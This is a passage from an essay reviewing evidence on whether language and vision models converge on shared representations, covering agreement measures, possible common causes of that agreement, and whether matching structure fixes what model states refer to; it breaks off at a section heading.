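Comparisons between individual pictures from different classes probably lower the overall figure. With 1,000 classes, nearly all pairs are of this kind. The models often disagree about questions such as whether one dog is more like a particular boat than another dog is like a particular anchor. Huh and colleagues thought these comparisons might not matter. It would therefore be too strong to conclude that text and vision models share nothing finer than categories. When the text model is given detailed descriptions, the two kinds of model agree to a fair extent about which pictures within a category are more alike, though far too little to pick the same ten neighbours from millions.

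### Do stronger language models agree more?

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether agreement has kept rising as language models improve. They fitted a straight line to the results for the 19 language models from the earlier study and checked how well it predicted the scores of 36 newer models, again on 1,024 Wikipedia items.

They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the new models' average every time. R² was 0.49 when they ranked models by how well they predict text and 0.30 when they ranked them by how well they choose a sensible ending for a passage, so the old line still had some predictive value. R² was negative, from −0.58 to −1.75, when they ranked models by tests of science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic. The newer models scored much better on those tests than the old ones, but their agreement with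 vision models had levelled off. This was also true of models with no further training after learning to predict text, and of all four sizes of DINOv2. With RSA and CKA, the old line failed on every test.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suggest that poor captions hide the trend. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer version of the vision model, on several sets of 1,024 captioned pictures. For each set, they correlated the neighbour score with the language models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

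| Captions | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| DOCCI: long, detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |
| WIT: short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| CC3M: short, generated by a model | 0.26 |

The trend held when a language model cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so Herbst and colleagues think that a caption's clarity and information matter, not its length. Agreement on the full DOCCI captions also correlated (0.73) with scores on ARC, a set of science questions, but not with scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. They suggest that science and general knowledge questions, unlike arithmetic, draw on knowledge of the world that vision models also need.

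With only 21 models, these correlations are imprecise. The rough 95% intervals are 0.32 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.66 and 0.04 to 0.74 for the correlation of 0.46. Several of the models also come from the same families, so they aren't 21 independent cases. There is fairly good evidence of a trend on DOCCI, but weaker evidence that it exceeds the trend on Wikipedia captions.

The two teams' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the teams asked different questions. Koepke and colleagues asked whether the trend among older models predicts the results for newer ones. Herbst and colleagues asked whether stronger models score higher across a set that includes both. If agreement rises and then levels off, the older trend will not predict the newer results, but stronger models may well still score higher across the whole set. Neither team finds that the relation reported in 2024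 holds up for arithmetic.

There are two possible explanations for the levelling off. Either recent language models have got about as close to vision models as they will get, or they may have improved in ways that can't be measured with short, noisy captions. One test would be to refit the trend line to the older models using the DOCCI captions. If the newer models followed that line, the original captions would be the cause of the levelling off.

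### How high the scores are

Good captions raise the scores as well as the trend. On DOCCI and COCO, two datasets with captions written by people, Herbst and colleagues found that the best pairs of a vision-only and a text-only model scored above 0.3, about twice the highest score from 2024. They compared these pairs with models trained to connect pictures and text, and with pairs of models trained on the same kind of data.

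| Models compared | Score at k = 10 on COCO | Score at k = 10 on DOCCI |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 (trained on pictures with text) | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| CLIP (trained on pictures with text) | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding (trained on pictures with text) | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Two models of the same modality | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The best unimodal pairings scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2 on both sets, though lower than Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Their lead over CLIP is surprising because neither model in a pairing had received the other's kind of data. But CLIP is trained to match a picture to its own caption, not to give pictures and captions the same neighbours. Its text encoder also takes only 77 tokens at a time, so Herbst and colleagues had to split the long DOCCI captions and average the results. This can't explain the COCO result, because COCO captions are short. On the Wikipedia captions,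 CLIP did better, scoring 0.20, while DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B reached only 0.14 with their best layers.

The comparison with same-modality pairs is more informative for the argument about content. Text and vision models share perhaps three of an item's ten neighbours on good captions, while two vision models or two language models share about five. So more than half of the shortfall from a perfect score is not due to the difference between text and pictures. A score of 0.3 is much closer to a realistic ceiling of 0.5 than to 1, but there is still a clear gap.

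Herbst and colleagues also found that agreement on the Wikipedia items was strongest in later layers, though never in the last one. They could compress the language models' embeddings from between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions to about 100 and keep most of the agreement. The shared structure is therefore a small part of what a language model encodes about a caption, and any conclusion about content drawn from the agreement applies only to that part.

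These scores are all averages over items. Saha, He and Khosla (2026) measured agreement item by item in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, and found that vision models agree most about clear and typical pictures. A moderate average may therefore combine strong agreement about clear pictures of typical dogs with very little agreement about a picture of a dog half hidden behind a sofa.

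### Two meanings of "local"

Gröger and colleagues concluded that local agreement persists, and Koepke and colleagues that it collapses, but they mean different things by "local". Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the pool. In a pool of 15 million, 1% is 150,000 items, and agreement about which 150,000 items are closest to a given item is not very local. Both groups found agreement at the 1% level, and only Koepke and colleagues tested agreement at a finer scale.

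Their results for overall geometry are harder to reconcile. Koepke and colleagues calibrated CKA as Gröger and colleagues did, and still found substantial agreement on the same Wikipedia pictures, rising from 0.66 to 0.82 as the new captions got longer. They argue that the poor quality of the original captions limited what Gröger and colleagues could detect, and point out that even language models agreed less with one another about those captions. This explanation is plausible, but Koepke and colleagues also found no sign that CKA rises with the strength of recent language models. Text and vision models probably share some overall geometry, but there is little evidence that they are coming to share more.

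The lack of a rising trend is a bigger problem for the platonic representation hypothesis than for the argument about distal content, because the models' present agreement can be evidence of a common cause whether or not it increases. A rising trend would still have helped the argument by suggesting that the models agree because they are good at their tasks and not because of a shared quirk.

### The grain an argument about content needs

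Two models don't have to agree on the ten nearest items among 15 million to support the claim that a state is about dogs. In the earlier example, a car's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose for one model and a car of the same make for the other. Both pose and make are properties of cars. Two people can both be describing a car even if one mentions only which way it was facing and the other mentions only the make. The models could likewise differ in which properties they attribute to the car.

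A low score in a very large pool could also have a less favourable explanation. The vision model may group the two cars because their pixels are similar, and the language model may group the captions because they contain the same name. Each model would then be following patterns in its own input, and they would disagree in the same way. The low score therefore counts against the hypothesis that models converge on one representation, but it isn't evidence either way about whether their states are about cars.

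Agreement can also be too coarse to show what a representation is about. If two models agreed only in separating animals from vehicles, this would be evidence of *some* common cause, since unrelated models would be unlikely to draw the same line. But it would fit many candidate contents equally well, including dogs, pets, furry things and whatever people tend to photograph in parks. To favour *dog* over these rivals, the models would have to group dogs together, including dogs that aren't pets, and leave out cats and wolves.

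The useful level of detail is therefore roughly that of ordinary categories and the borders between them. The best evidence at this level comes from comparing ImageNet classes, many of which are narrower than "dog". Text and vision models agreed fairly well on these classes, though less than any pair of vision models did. The neighbour scores of about 0.3 on good captions are consistent with this, but they are weaker evidence about borders, because a pool of 1,024 everyday pictures may contain no wolves to compare with the dogs.

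If a state's content depends on its place in the whole network of states, as Kiefer and Hohwy hold, then agreement about how dogs relate to boats matters, as well as agreement about dogs and their immediate neighbours. Of these measures, RSA over all pictures comes closest to measuring this wider agreement, and text and vision models do worst on it. A teleosemantic theory doesn't require wider agreement, since a state could have the function of indicating dogs in two systems that disagree about everything else.

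Premise 1 is true in a limited form. Text and vision models agree well above chance about how ordinary categories relate to one another, but they do not share a single representation. The agreement is most useful for the argument at the level of ordinary categories, but this is probably also where people influence both kinds of data most. People decided which animals to call dogs, and the ImageNet classes are named by words. This makes it hardest at this level to tell whether the common cause is dogs or the people who talk about them.

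## Whether the common cause is the world or the people who describe it

Text-only and vision models might agree about ordinary categories because of dogs and other things in the world, because of the people who describe and photograph those things, or because engineers build the networks in similar ways. Premises 2 to 4 of the argument from convergence require that dogs, and the patterns in which they occur with other things, explain a good part of the agreement.

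### How dogs and people affect the data

A dog affects text only through people, but it affects a photograph directly, through the light it reflects. People affect photographs too, by deciding where to point the camera, which photographs to upload, which go into a training set and, for some models, what label each gets.

The causal graph therefore has an arrow from dogs to pixels, a chain from dogs through people to words, and another arrow from people to pixels. The last arrow makes people a common cause of pixels and words, along with dogs. Without it, the two routes would separate at the dog, as the sight and sound of a bursting balloon separate at the balloon.

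Ramidi and Scharp describe how far this influence extends. An ordinary camera records light with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres because human eyes respond to that range. People usually hold it near eye level, and JPEG compression discards details that they tend not to notice. These choices mostly remove information. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) mentions the ultraviolet patterns on flowers, which bees see and people don't. Ordinary photographs and most writing leave these patterns out. Two models can't disagree about something that neither has encountered, so these omissions may raise agreement a little, but they don't explain why both models put dogs near wolves.

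People's choices about what to record are a bigger problem. Suppose that dogs spend 2% of their time on a leash, but that 30% of the dogs in photographs and 30% of the dogs in stories are on one, because people mostly photograph and write about dogs when they are out with them. Premise 2 requires the world to screen off the photographs from the text. Here it doesn't, because both 30% figures also depend on what people pay attention to. Someone who knew the true figure of 2% could still predict the figure for stories better if she also knew the figure for photographs.

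Even here, attention can't be the whole cause. It has multiplied the association between dogs and leashes by fifteen, but the association is real, since people walk dogs on leashes and don't walk boats. So Premise 2 is probably false about exact frequencies, but it may be close enough to true about which things go together.

### What would remain with people held fixed

One might hope to measure people's share of the agreement with statistics. Suppose that volunteers rate how similar various pictures are. The text model's similarities correlate 0.8 with their ratings, and the image model's correlate 0.6. If the ratings captured the only link between the models, the models' similarities would correlate 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with each other. If they actually correlate 0.60, the correlation that remains after holding the ratings fixed is

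(0.60 − 0.48) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.6²)) = 0.25.

Controlling for human ratings can't show how much of the convergence is due to the world and how much is due to people. In the causal graph, text depends on dogs only through people, so holding fixed everything that people noticed and thought would also block the path from dogs to text. No convergence would remain, even if people had passed on the structure of the world perfectly. If some convergence remains after controlling for the ratings, that suggests only that the ratings missed part of what people noticed, or that the networks have similar designs.

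Koepke and colleagues found that models agree fairly well about which pictures are more alike even within a single ImageNet class. Shared class names therefore aren't the whole cause of the models' agreement, since every picture in a class has the same name. Finer human distinctions could still be responsible, because the language models in that test received detailed descriptions from another model, which had learned from human writing.

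Labels give people an especially direct influence on an image model. If shared names were the main cause of convergence, vision models that learn from labels should match text better than those that don't. Ramidi and Scharp report a study by Luo and colleagues in which DINO, which learns from unlabelled pictures, matched word embeddings better than label-trained models did. But He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, compared networks of the same size trained on the same pictures, and found that one trained on labels with a method called AugReg matched language models better than DINO. AugReg did worse with a larger collection of labelled pictures. Labels don't seem to give a consistent advantage, which counts somewhat against names as the main cause. However, people also choose the pictures in unlabelled collections, so they can still influence models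 trained without labels.

The possible causes make different predictions:

| Possible cause of the agreement | Pictures within one category | Text and photographs from groups with different habits | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, leashes and how they go together | Agreement | Mostly unchanged | Little agreement |
| Shared names for categories | No agreement | Less agreement where the names differ | Little agreement |
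| Shared experience and interests | Agreement | Less agreement where the experience differs | Little agreement |
| Similar networks | Perhaps some agreement | Unchanged | Agreement |

To tell whether the common cause is dogs or people's experience of dogs, researchers would have to vary the people and keep the dogs the same. Ramidi and Scharp suggest comparing models trained on data from different cultures. They also suggest comparing text and image models with recordings from the brains of other primates, since people in every culture have much the same eyes and brains. They worry that all our data comes from Earth, with its particular light and gravity, and that models of another planet might not match. That would be a problem for a claim about the whole universe, but not for premise 4, because dogs live on Earth too.

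### Dragons and the world as people experience it

Ramidi and Scharp trace the agreement to the world as people experience it. They find five claims in Huh and colleagues' paper and defend only the weakest, that models share a structure. The other four claims presuppose this one. Ramidi and Scharp reject the claim about fundamental reality and take no position on whether the shared structure is growing, accurate or becoming more accurate.

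Premise 4 concerns what causes the shared structure, not whether the structure is accurate, so it isn't one of the five. Two people who look at a stick in water may agree that it looks bent. The stick and the water cause their agreement, even though the stick is straight. So one could accept premise 4 and still deny that the models represent the world accurately.

Ramidi and Scharp's example of dragons is a harder case for premise 4. If words for dragons and pictures of them share a structure, no dragon caused it, so writers and painters must have produced it by learning the same stories. Text and pictures can therefore agree even if the things they depict played no part in causing the agreement.

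But every picture of a dragon comes from someone with an idea of what dragons look like, while a photograph of a dog depends on the dog, whatever the photographer believes. He and colleagues ask whether illustrations match text as well as photographs do. If pictures of dragons matched text as well as photographs of dogs did, a shared human tradition would be enough to produce that level of agreement. If they matched less well, the dogs' direct effect on the photographs may be contributing to the match, though artists might also just disagree about what dragons look like.

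Ramidi and Scharp explain the agreement in general by quoting Anders Søgaard, who says that words used together tend to refer to things that occur together in our experience. Someone describing a hiking trip is likely to use "mountain", "trail" and "camping", so a language model puts these words close together. Patterns among things cause patterns in experience, which cause patterns in text and pictures. This chain begins in the world, so the disagreement with premise 4 is smaller than it first appears.

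Ramidi and Scharp illustrate the chain with two people looking at the same dog. One photographs the dog and the other describes it. The description can contain only what its author noticed or assumed, but the photograph may show a second dog in the background that neither person saw. Ramidi and Scharp's account therefore fits text better than it fits photographs.

### Shared practice and shared demands

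*Reality and Practice*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, emphasizes what people do rather than what they experience. It accepts the evidence for convergence and the use of kernels to measure it, but points out that kernels compare only relations within each model. The formal argument ends with a statistic about which things occur together and does not require an ideal reality behind that statistic. The paper draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy to interpret the models as converging on a system of use.

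Wittgenstein thought that many categories have no defining feature, only overlapping similarities, which he called *family resemblance*. *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026) gives his example of games. Board games, card games and athletic competitions share no single feature, but they overlap in features such as skill, competition and rules. He also held that using a word correctly depends on a shared practice. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a system can match the regularities of human language without taking part in the practices of use and correction that give them significance. This is an objection to premise 5, about content. The appeal to practice also bears on premise 4, because a practice can be a common cause. For example, people walk their dogs and buy leashes, then photograph and talk about the dogs and the leashes.

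*Reality and Practice* concedes a good deal to the realist by adding that this happens under physical constraint. We put a leash on a dog because it has a neck and might run off, and we anchor a boat because it drifts. We can't explain why these practices differ without mentioning dogs and boats. So practice can hardly replace the world as a cause, though it may explain why the models share some of the world's patterns and not others.

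The reading does make predictions of its own. A chessboard on a table looks more like a meal than a football match, but people call both chess and football games, so a text model can learn to group them. A vision model trained without labels is much less likely to do so. If practice were the main cause, the two models should agree about games as well as they agree about dogs. *Reality and Practice* also describes the shared structure as a snapshot of a changing practice, so one could compare text from 1900 with photographs from today. Horses used to pull carts and now mostly carry riders for pleasure, but their shape has barely changed. A drop in agreement about what horses are associated with would therefore be a sign that practice shapes the representations.

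Bosch and colleagues give an account that doesn't depend on people. They think systems share structure where they face similar constraints, including their senses, goals and the data they learn from. For example, echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers can all indicate a solid obstacle. Bosch and colleagues suggest that language and vision models are similar because both must represent the same coarse causal structure to perform well. If so, premise 4 is true, because that causal structure belongs to the world.

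Bosch and colleagues reject the idea that every capable system converges towards a single best model of the world. Mantis shrimp have sixteen types of light receptor and people have three, and some birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field. These differences are adaptations to different ways of life, not errors. This is a good objection to the platonic representation hypothesis, but premise 4 doesn't require that there be only one good way to represent dogs.

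### People as instruments

A realist can accept that text reaches us only through people but argue that people, like instruments, may transmit the world's structure without replacing it. For example, a diary of thermometer readings depends on the air temperature only through the mercury, but it is still a good guide to how cold the winter was.

This reply doesn't yet explain why the relevant cause is the air's temperature rather than the height of the mercury, which the diary follows even more closely. A second record helps. Suppose someone else notes when a nearby pond freezes, and it freezes on the days when the diary shows low readings. The mercury doesn't affect the pond, so it can't explain the agreement, but the air's temperature can because it affects both the mercury and the pond.

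Photographs can help distinguish whether a text model's structure comes from the world or from people's experience of it. Taken alone, the structure fits people's experience of dogs at least as well as it fits dogs. But nobody's experience of a dog affects the light that the dog reflects. To the extent that a vision model's structure comes from that light, agreement between the two models is evidence that the common cause is the dog rather than people's experience of it. This kind of evidence seems to me unable to rule out people's influence altogether, because people also choose the photographs.

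The comparison gets weaker as people's choices shape the collection more, just as the pond would be poor evidence if its observer went out only when the thermometer read low.

Instruments, including our senses, also have quirks. Ramidi and Scharp mention John Locke's observation that lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to a hand that has been in hot water. The words "hot" and "cold" therefore partly reflect the state of our bodies. Cameras don't have this quirk, so agreement with photographs is less likely to come from it, but it could still come from a quirk that cameras and people share.

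A sceptic could also grant that something outside us causes the agreement but deny that it is already divided into dogs and boats. Landau and Keren point out that a modest reading of the platonic representation hypothesis leaves open the nature of the underlying reality. Similarly, the pond example shows that the diary and the ice have a common cause outside the thermometer, but not whether that cause is best described as temperature or as the motion of molecules.

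### Shared architecture

The convergence might come from the networks themselves. Many recent language and vision models are *transformers*, networks built from the same kind of layer, and engineers train them with similar methods. Ramidi and Scharp compare this to saving documents and photographs as ZIP files, which gives them a common format however different their contents are.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested how architecture affects the similarity between language models. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 trained models and to untrained models with random weights. The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones. Their average CKA was 0.864, compared with 0.612, and they shared 59% of their five nearest neighbours, compared with 44%. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture,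 and that training makes them less alike.

This is less surprising given that all the models received the same text. A network with random weights still tends to give similar inputs similar embeddings, so two such networks will both put similarly worded problems close together, though neither has learned anything. The trained models also scored 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could predict whether a model would answer correctly, but 0.274 in the layers after that. If the average of 0.612 includes the later layers, some of the drop may come from models preparing different answers.

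Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who takes a high score between two language models as evidence that both have learned about the world. Models can evidently agree without getting things right, since the same study found that they were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the opposite was true in mathematics.

The implications across modalities are more limited, because an untrained vision network would preserve similarities among pixels and an untrained language network would preserve similarities among words, and these needn't match. They might match a little, since pictures of beaches share colours and their captions share words. Usama and Chang tested only text, so their experiment doesn't show how much. A control that gave real pictures and their captions to untrained networks of both kinds would show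 this.

Shuffling the captions, as Gröger and colleagues did, is not a substitute, because it destroys this match too. But it does show that architecture alone doesn't produce agreement. A study by He and colleagues found that agreement stayed around zero when they assigned captions to the wrong pictures, even though the networks were the same. Architecture might still strengthen a relation that already exists between pictures and captions.

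Studies that compare language models with human brain activity show why untrained controls matter. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 of them. Several found that larger models match the brain better. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, this advantage shrank or reversed. Another study in the review found that the match improves with training. Lin's result and this one can both be true if training helps but raw scores exaggerate how much it helps in larger models.

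### Agreement that follows human judgement

He and colleagues looked for signs that the agreement between text and vision models is about meaning. They fitted a linear map to predict one model's embeddings from the other's, then measured how well its predictions for new items correlated with the actual embeddings.

One test used 1,000 cases in which a person had typed a prompt, received two generated pictures and chosen the better one. The preferred pictures matched the text better than the rejected ones across all pairs of models. So the agreement follows human judgements even when both pictures were made from the same prompt.

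This could suggest that people are the common cause, but a realist would predict it too. If one picture shows a normal dog and the other a dog with five legs, people will probably prefer the first, which is also more like the dogs in the vision model's training photographs. To separate the explanations, researchers would need cases in which human judgement conflicts with the facts about dogs.

He and colleagues also edited photographs. In their main set of models, turning pictures grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did little to reduce agreement with the captions. Removing the background reduced it, and removing the objects reduced it more. This is evidence that the agreement depends on the things in the scene rather than on superficial properties of the pixels. It doesn't establish whether the agreement comes from the things themselves or from people's ideas of them, because the edits removed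 things that people would both see and mention.

Averaging the embeddings of several captions for one picture increased agreement. The instrument analogy may explain why. Suppose that each of n thermometers gives the true temperature, plus an independent error with variance s², plus an error that all of them share. Averaging the readings reduces the variance from the independent errors to s²/n but leaves the shared error unchanged. Similarly, averaging captions could remove each writer's peculiarities, but not a bias that all the writers share. The analogy is limited because people wrote only five of the captions for each picture. A Gemini model, given only those five, paraphrased them to produce the rest, so any gain from adding the paraphrases came from varying the wording and not from new observers.

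### Molecules and galaxies

Models of molecules can be used to test whether convergence requires human experience. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of characters that lists its atoms and bonds, and others receive the positions of its atoms in space. Agreement between these two kinds was higher than any that Huh and colleagues had found between language and vision models. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures agreed nearly twice as well as the best cases for small molecules. Materials models that predicted energy more accurately were more similar to the best model.

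How atoms bond has little to do with what people find interesting or easy to see, so convergence doesn't seem to require human experience. But the channels are not very independent. A string and a set of coordinates are two records of one molecule, much like a caption and its picture, and for the small molecules in this test they contain mostly the same information. Many of the models also learned from energies calculated with density functional theory, an approximate method, so they may all have learned any systematic errors it has.

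On materials like those in their training data, models trained on the same data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture did. That is a reason for caution about premise 4, because agreement caused only by matter shouldn't depend so much on which dataset the models shared. On molecules unlike those in their training data, the models grouped by architecture instead. Nearly all of them performed poorly, and their embeddings contained almost the same information and lacked important details. They agreed less about which molecules were close together but more about the overall arrangement. So some agreement remained far from the training data, but it came from the networks and not from matter.

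Agreement that comes from architecture varies with the design of the networks and occurs alongside poor predictions, so researchers can recognize it. They could apply the same check to text and vision models by testing them on scenes unlike those in their training data.

The best evidence that the world is the common cause would be a match between the models' representations and something people had measured independently of the models. According to Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, seven separately trained materials models organize the chemical elements in the same periodic pattern. Chemists knew of that pattern long before these models existed.

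Astronomy allows a similar comparison. In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues compared models on telescope images of galaxies and on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy sends at each wavelength. Agreement between models generally rose with their capacity. In a later paper with the same title, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues propose measuring convergence against the physical quantities astronomers already use to describe galaxies. If two models agree with each other and also with such a quantity, the galaxies themselves explain the agreement much better than people's interest in them does.

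Researchers could do something similar for dogs by measuring the skulls and legs of many breeds and separately asking people how similar the breeds look. In some cases the measurements and the ratings would disagree. If the structure that text and vision models share matched the measurements in those cases, that would be evidence that the common cause is the dogs themselves rather than people's impressions of them.

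## Whether matching structure fixes what states refer to

Suppose that text-only and vision models agree in structure because both track how dogs, leashes and other things go together. Premise 5 of the argument from convergence adds that tracking the world in this way is enough for the models' states to be about it. A structuralist could defend this premise by claiming that a state represents dogs if its place among the other states matches the place of dogs among other things. Ramidi and Scharp lean towards this view when they argue that the information in an embedding is relational, so that a vector has no meaning apart from the others. But philosophers have long had reasons to doubt that relations alone can determine what anything represents.

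### Two assignments that preserve every relation

In the four-event world from the formal argument, swapping dogs with boats and leashes with anchors leaves every count unchanged. So if a model trained there has four states, with distances that reflect the counts, both of these assignments fit:

| State | One assignment | Another assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | boat |
| 2 | leash | anchor |
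| 3 | boat | dog |
| 4 | anchor | leash |

On either assignment, states 1 and 2 stand for things that occur together 30 times, and states 1 and 3 stand for things that occur together 10 times. The relations among the states therefore give no reason to think that state 1 is about dogs rather than boats. Of the 24 ways to assign the four states to the four things, eight preserve every count.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that reference faces this problem even without a convenient symmetry. If we pair each dog with a different boat, we can reinterpret "dog" to refer to the boats and "barks" to apply to a boat whenever its paired dog barks. "Dogs bark" is still true, but it is now about boats. If we reinterpret every other word to match, every sentence keeps its truth value. So even if everything we believe is true, that doesn't settle what our words refer to.

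Williams traces worries of this kind back at least to the mathematician Max Newman. Bertrand Russell had held that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, a view that *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) compares to the way some researchers talk about discovering the factors behind a network's data. Newman replied in 1928 that this claim is nearly empty. For example, we can write a list that links the first of four coins to the second with the number 30, the third to the fourth with 30, and every other pair with 10. A list of pairs is a relation, so the coins have the structure of the four-event world. We can do this for any structure and any collection with enough members. If we claim that the world has a certain structure but don't specify which relations make it up, we claim only that the world contains enough things. Russell admitted in a letter that Newman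 was right.

A structuralist can reply that rich structures have few symmetries. Suppose the counts in the four-event world had been 30 for dogs and leashes, 28 for boats and anchors, 12 for dogs and boats, 9 for leashes and boats, 6 for dogs and anchors, and 4 for leashes and anchors. Then only one of the 24 ways to assign states to events preserves all the counts. For example, state 1 belongs to the pairs with counts of 30, 12 and 6, so it can only be matched with dogs. A model of the real world encodes thousands of things, so a perfect symmetry would be a remarkable coincidence.

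This answers the four-state example but not Newman or Putnam, because one can also list six different numbers for the coins, or six million for a larger collection. To exclude such lists, the structuralist has to require that the relations in the world be real ones, such as occurring together, and not made up to fit. That requirement is reasonable, and it resembles Schulte's naturalness condition, applied to relations instead of things. But it means that structure doesn't fix content by itself, because the reply from richness works only after something else has settled which relation the distances between states stand for.

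Once that is settled, it is an empirical question whether the structure is rich enough. It might not be, because language contains near-symmetries. For example, *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) points out that "dog", "cat" and "rabbit" can each complete "My pet is a" after a clue, such as that the animal barks or purrs. Over many such contexts, swapping the animals leaves the whole set of predictions almost unchanged, as long as barking and purring are swapped too. To tell dogs from cats by structure alone, a system would have to rely on facts that break the symmetry, such as that dogs go for walks on leashes.

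*Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) proves that an ideal model can learn to predict encrypted text almost as well as if it had the key, provided the text is long enough. Each text is encrypted by swapping its symbols at random, with a new key for every text. This result seems to help the structuralist, because it suggests that the patterns in a text reveal its key. But the proof holds for every possible language, including perfectly symmetrical ones, where several keys fit equally well and lead to the same predictions, so the model doesn't have to find the right one. A system can therefore predict its input very well even when the structure of that input doesn't determine which of two assignments is correct.

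### Matching words to pictures without pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tested whether items in a vision model can be matched to items in a language model using only the relations within each model, which they call blind matching. For each class of pictures, such as cats or trucks, they averaged the vision model's embeddings into a single point. They did the same with a language model's embeddings of several phrases for each class. Then they calculated the distances between classes in each model and looked for the assignment of picture classes to word classes that minimized the difference between the two sets of distances. With ten classes there are 3,628,800 possible assignments, few enough to find the best one exactly.

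A random assignment gets one class in ten right on average, and most of the models did better. DINOv2 did best, with up to 80% of classes right on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and up to 100% on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. The classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. If the models shared only the distinction between animals and vehicles, an assignment based on it would get 20% of classes right on average. So the best results require the models to share finer relations, such as how close a deer is to a horse and to a frog.

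Schnaus and colleagues also built an image classifier that needed no labelled pictures. They grouped the CIFAR-10 pictures into ten clusters by similarity, matched the clusters to the ten class names, and gave every picture the name of its cluster. The best pair of vision and language models labelled 51.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The same vision model with a different language model labelled 37.3% correctly.

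These results are striking for models that never received a picture together with its name, but small sets of classes make the task easier. Ten fairly distinct classes are easier to tell apart than the hundreds of similar things that a model encodes. When Schnaus and colleagues used larger sets, accuracy fell as they added classes. They also built those larger sets from the classes on which the two models agreed best, and selecting these required knowing the correct assignment.

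The researchers also gave both models the same list of classes, so each group of pictures had exactly one correct word. *RankAlign* (2026), which describes a similar method, states that people still supply the classes on each side, though not the links between them. Outside such experiments, a system has no ready-made list of ten things to match to ten words.

A comparison of search methods shows how much the result can depend on small differences in fit. In one ten-class problem, random assignments had an average mismatch of 1.81, and the best assignment had a mismatch of 0.32 and got every class right. A standard approximate method reached 0.55, about 85% of the way from random to best, but got only 38% of the classes right. If the distances in either model had been slightly different, a mostly wrong assignment might have fitted best. Schnaus and colleagues mention symmetry as a source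 of ambiguity.

Some of the structure that makes matching possible may not come from training. In a separate test with captioned pictures, Schnaus and colleagues found that the agreement between models fell steadily as they shuffled the captions. They report the same result for vision and language networks with random weights. So pictures and their captions seem to share some structure that even untrained networks preserve.

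### Larger collections

Later methods match individual pictures and captions instead of whole classes. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, gave a vision model the pictures from one half of a captioned collection and a language model the captions from the other half, so none of the captions described any of the pictures. Their method sorts each model's embeddings into 30 clusters and matches the two sets of clusters by the distances within each set. From this rough match, it finds a rotation that aligns the two sets of embeddings, then repeatedly pairs nearby items and uses those pairs to improve the rotation.

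The researchers tested the rotation on new pictures by counting how many wrong captions were closer to a picture than its own caption was. In a set of 1,000 captions, guessing would put about 500 ahead of the right one. The method put an average of 154 ahead across 21 pairs of models. When the captions came from a different collection, the number rose to 236. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, would put less than one ahead. So structure alone can usually identify the kind of scene, but not the particular picture.

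Balestriero and LeCun got better results with the same procedure by changing how the language model learns. Their text network learned from pairs of related views instead of predicting the next token, and it would rank only about 18 in every 1,000 captions ahead of the right one. A network trained on the same texts by next-token prediction failed. Whether structure is rich enough to single out one assignment therefore depends on what training leads a network to encode, as well as on the world.

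Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) report the most accurate result so far in *From Pairwise to Collective*. They combined seven vision encoders into one space and three text encoders into another before searching for a rotation between the two. Combining encoders requires no captions, since all the vision encoders can process the same pictures. About 10 captions in 1,000 ranked ahead of the right one, compared with 146 when they matched one vision encoder to one text encoder at a time. A rotation fitted on 41,391 true pairs still did better, at about 4 in 1,000.

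For everyday scenes, then, the reply from richness has good support. The same study also found cases where it fails. On radiology scans and their reports, and on molecules and their descriptions, the matches were no better than chance:

| Data | Captions in 1,000 ahead of the right one, matching by structure | Same, with a rotation fitted on true pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 10 | 4 |
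| Radiology scans | 510 | 150 |
| Molecules | 524 | 56 |

A rotation that matches molecules to their descriptions fairly well exists, since the researchers could find it when they had the true pairs. The nearly random rotation scored higher than the correct one on the method's measure of fit, so the search didn't simply miss the correct one.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks a state refers to whatever fits the structure best. The text model's state for a certain molecule would then refer to some other molecule, which nobody would accept. We know which description goes with which molecule from how the description came to be written, not from how well it fits. A structuralist could reply that this measure of fit is crude and that a fuller comparison would favour the correct pairs. That might be true, but the measurements so far don't show it. Yin and colleagues can often detect a failed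 match without using true pairs, by checking whether it agrees with matches made through other encoders. On everyday scenes, this check scored a successful match above a failed one about 97% of the time, and it also flagged the failures on scans and molecules. But it shows only that a match has probably failed, not which match is correct.

### Matching two models is not matching either to the world

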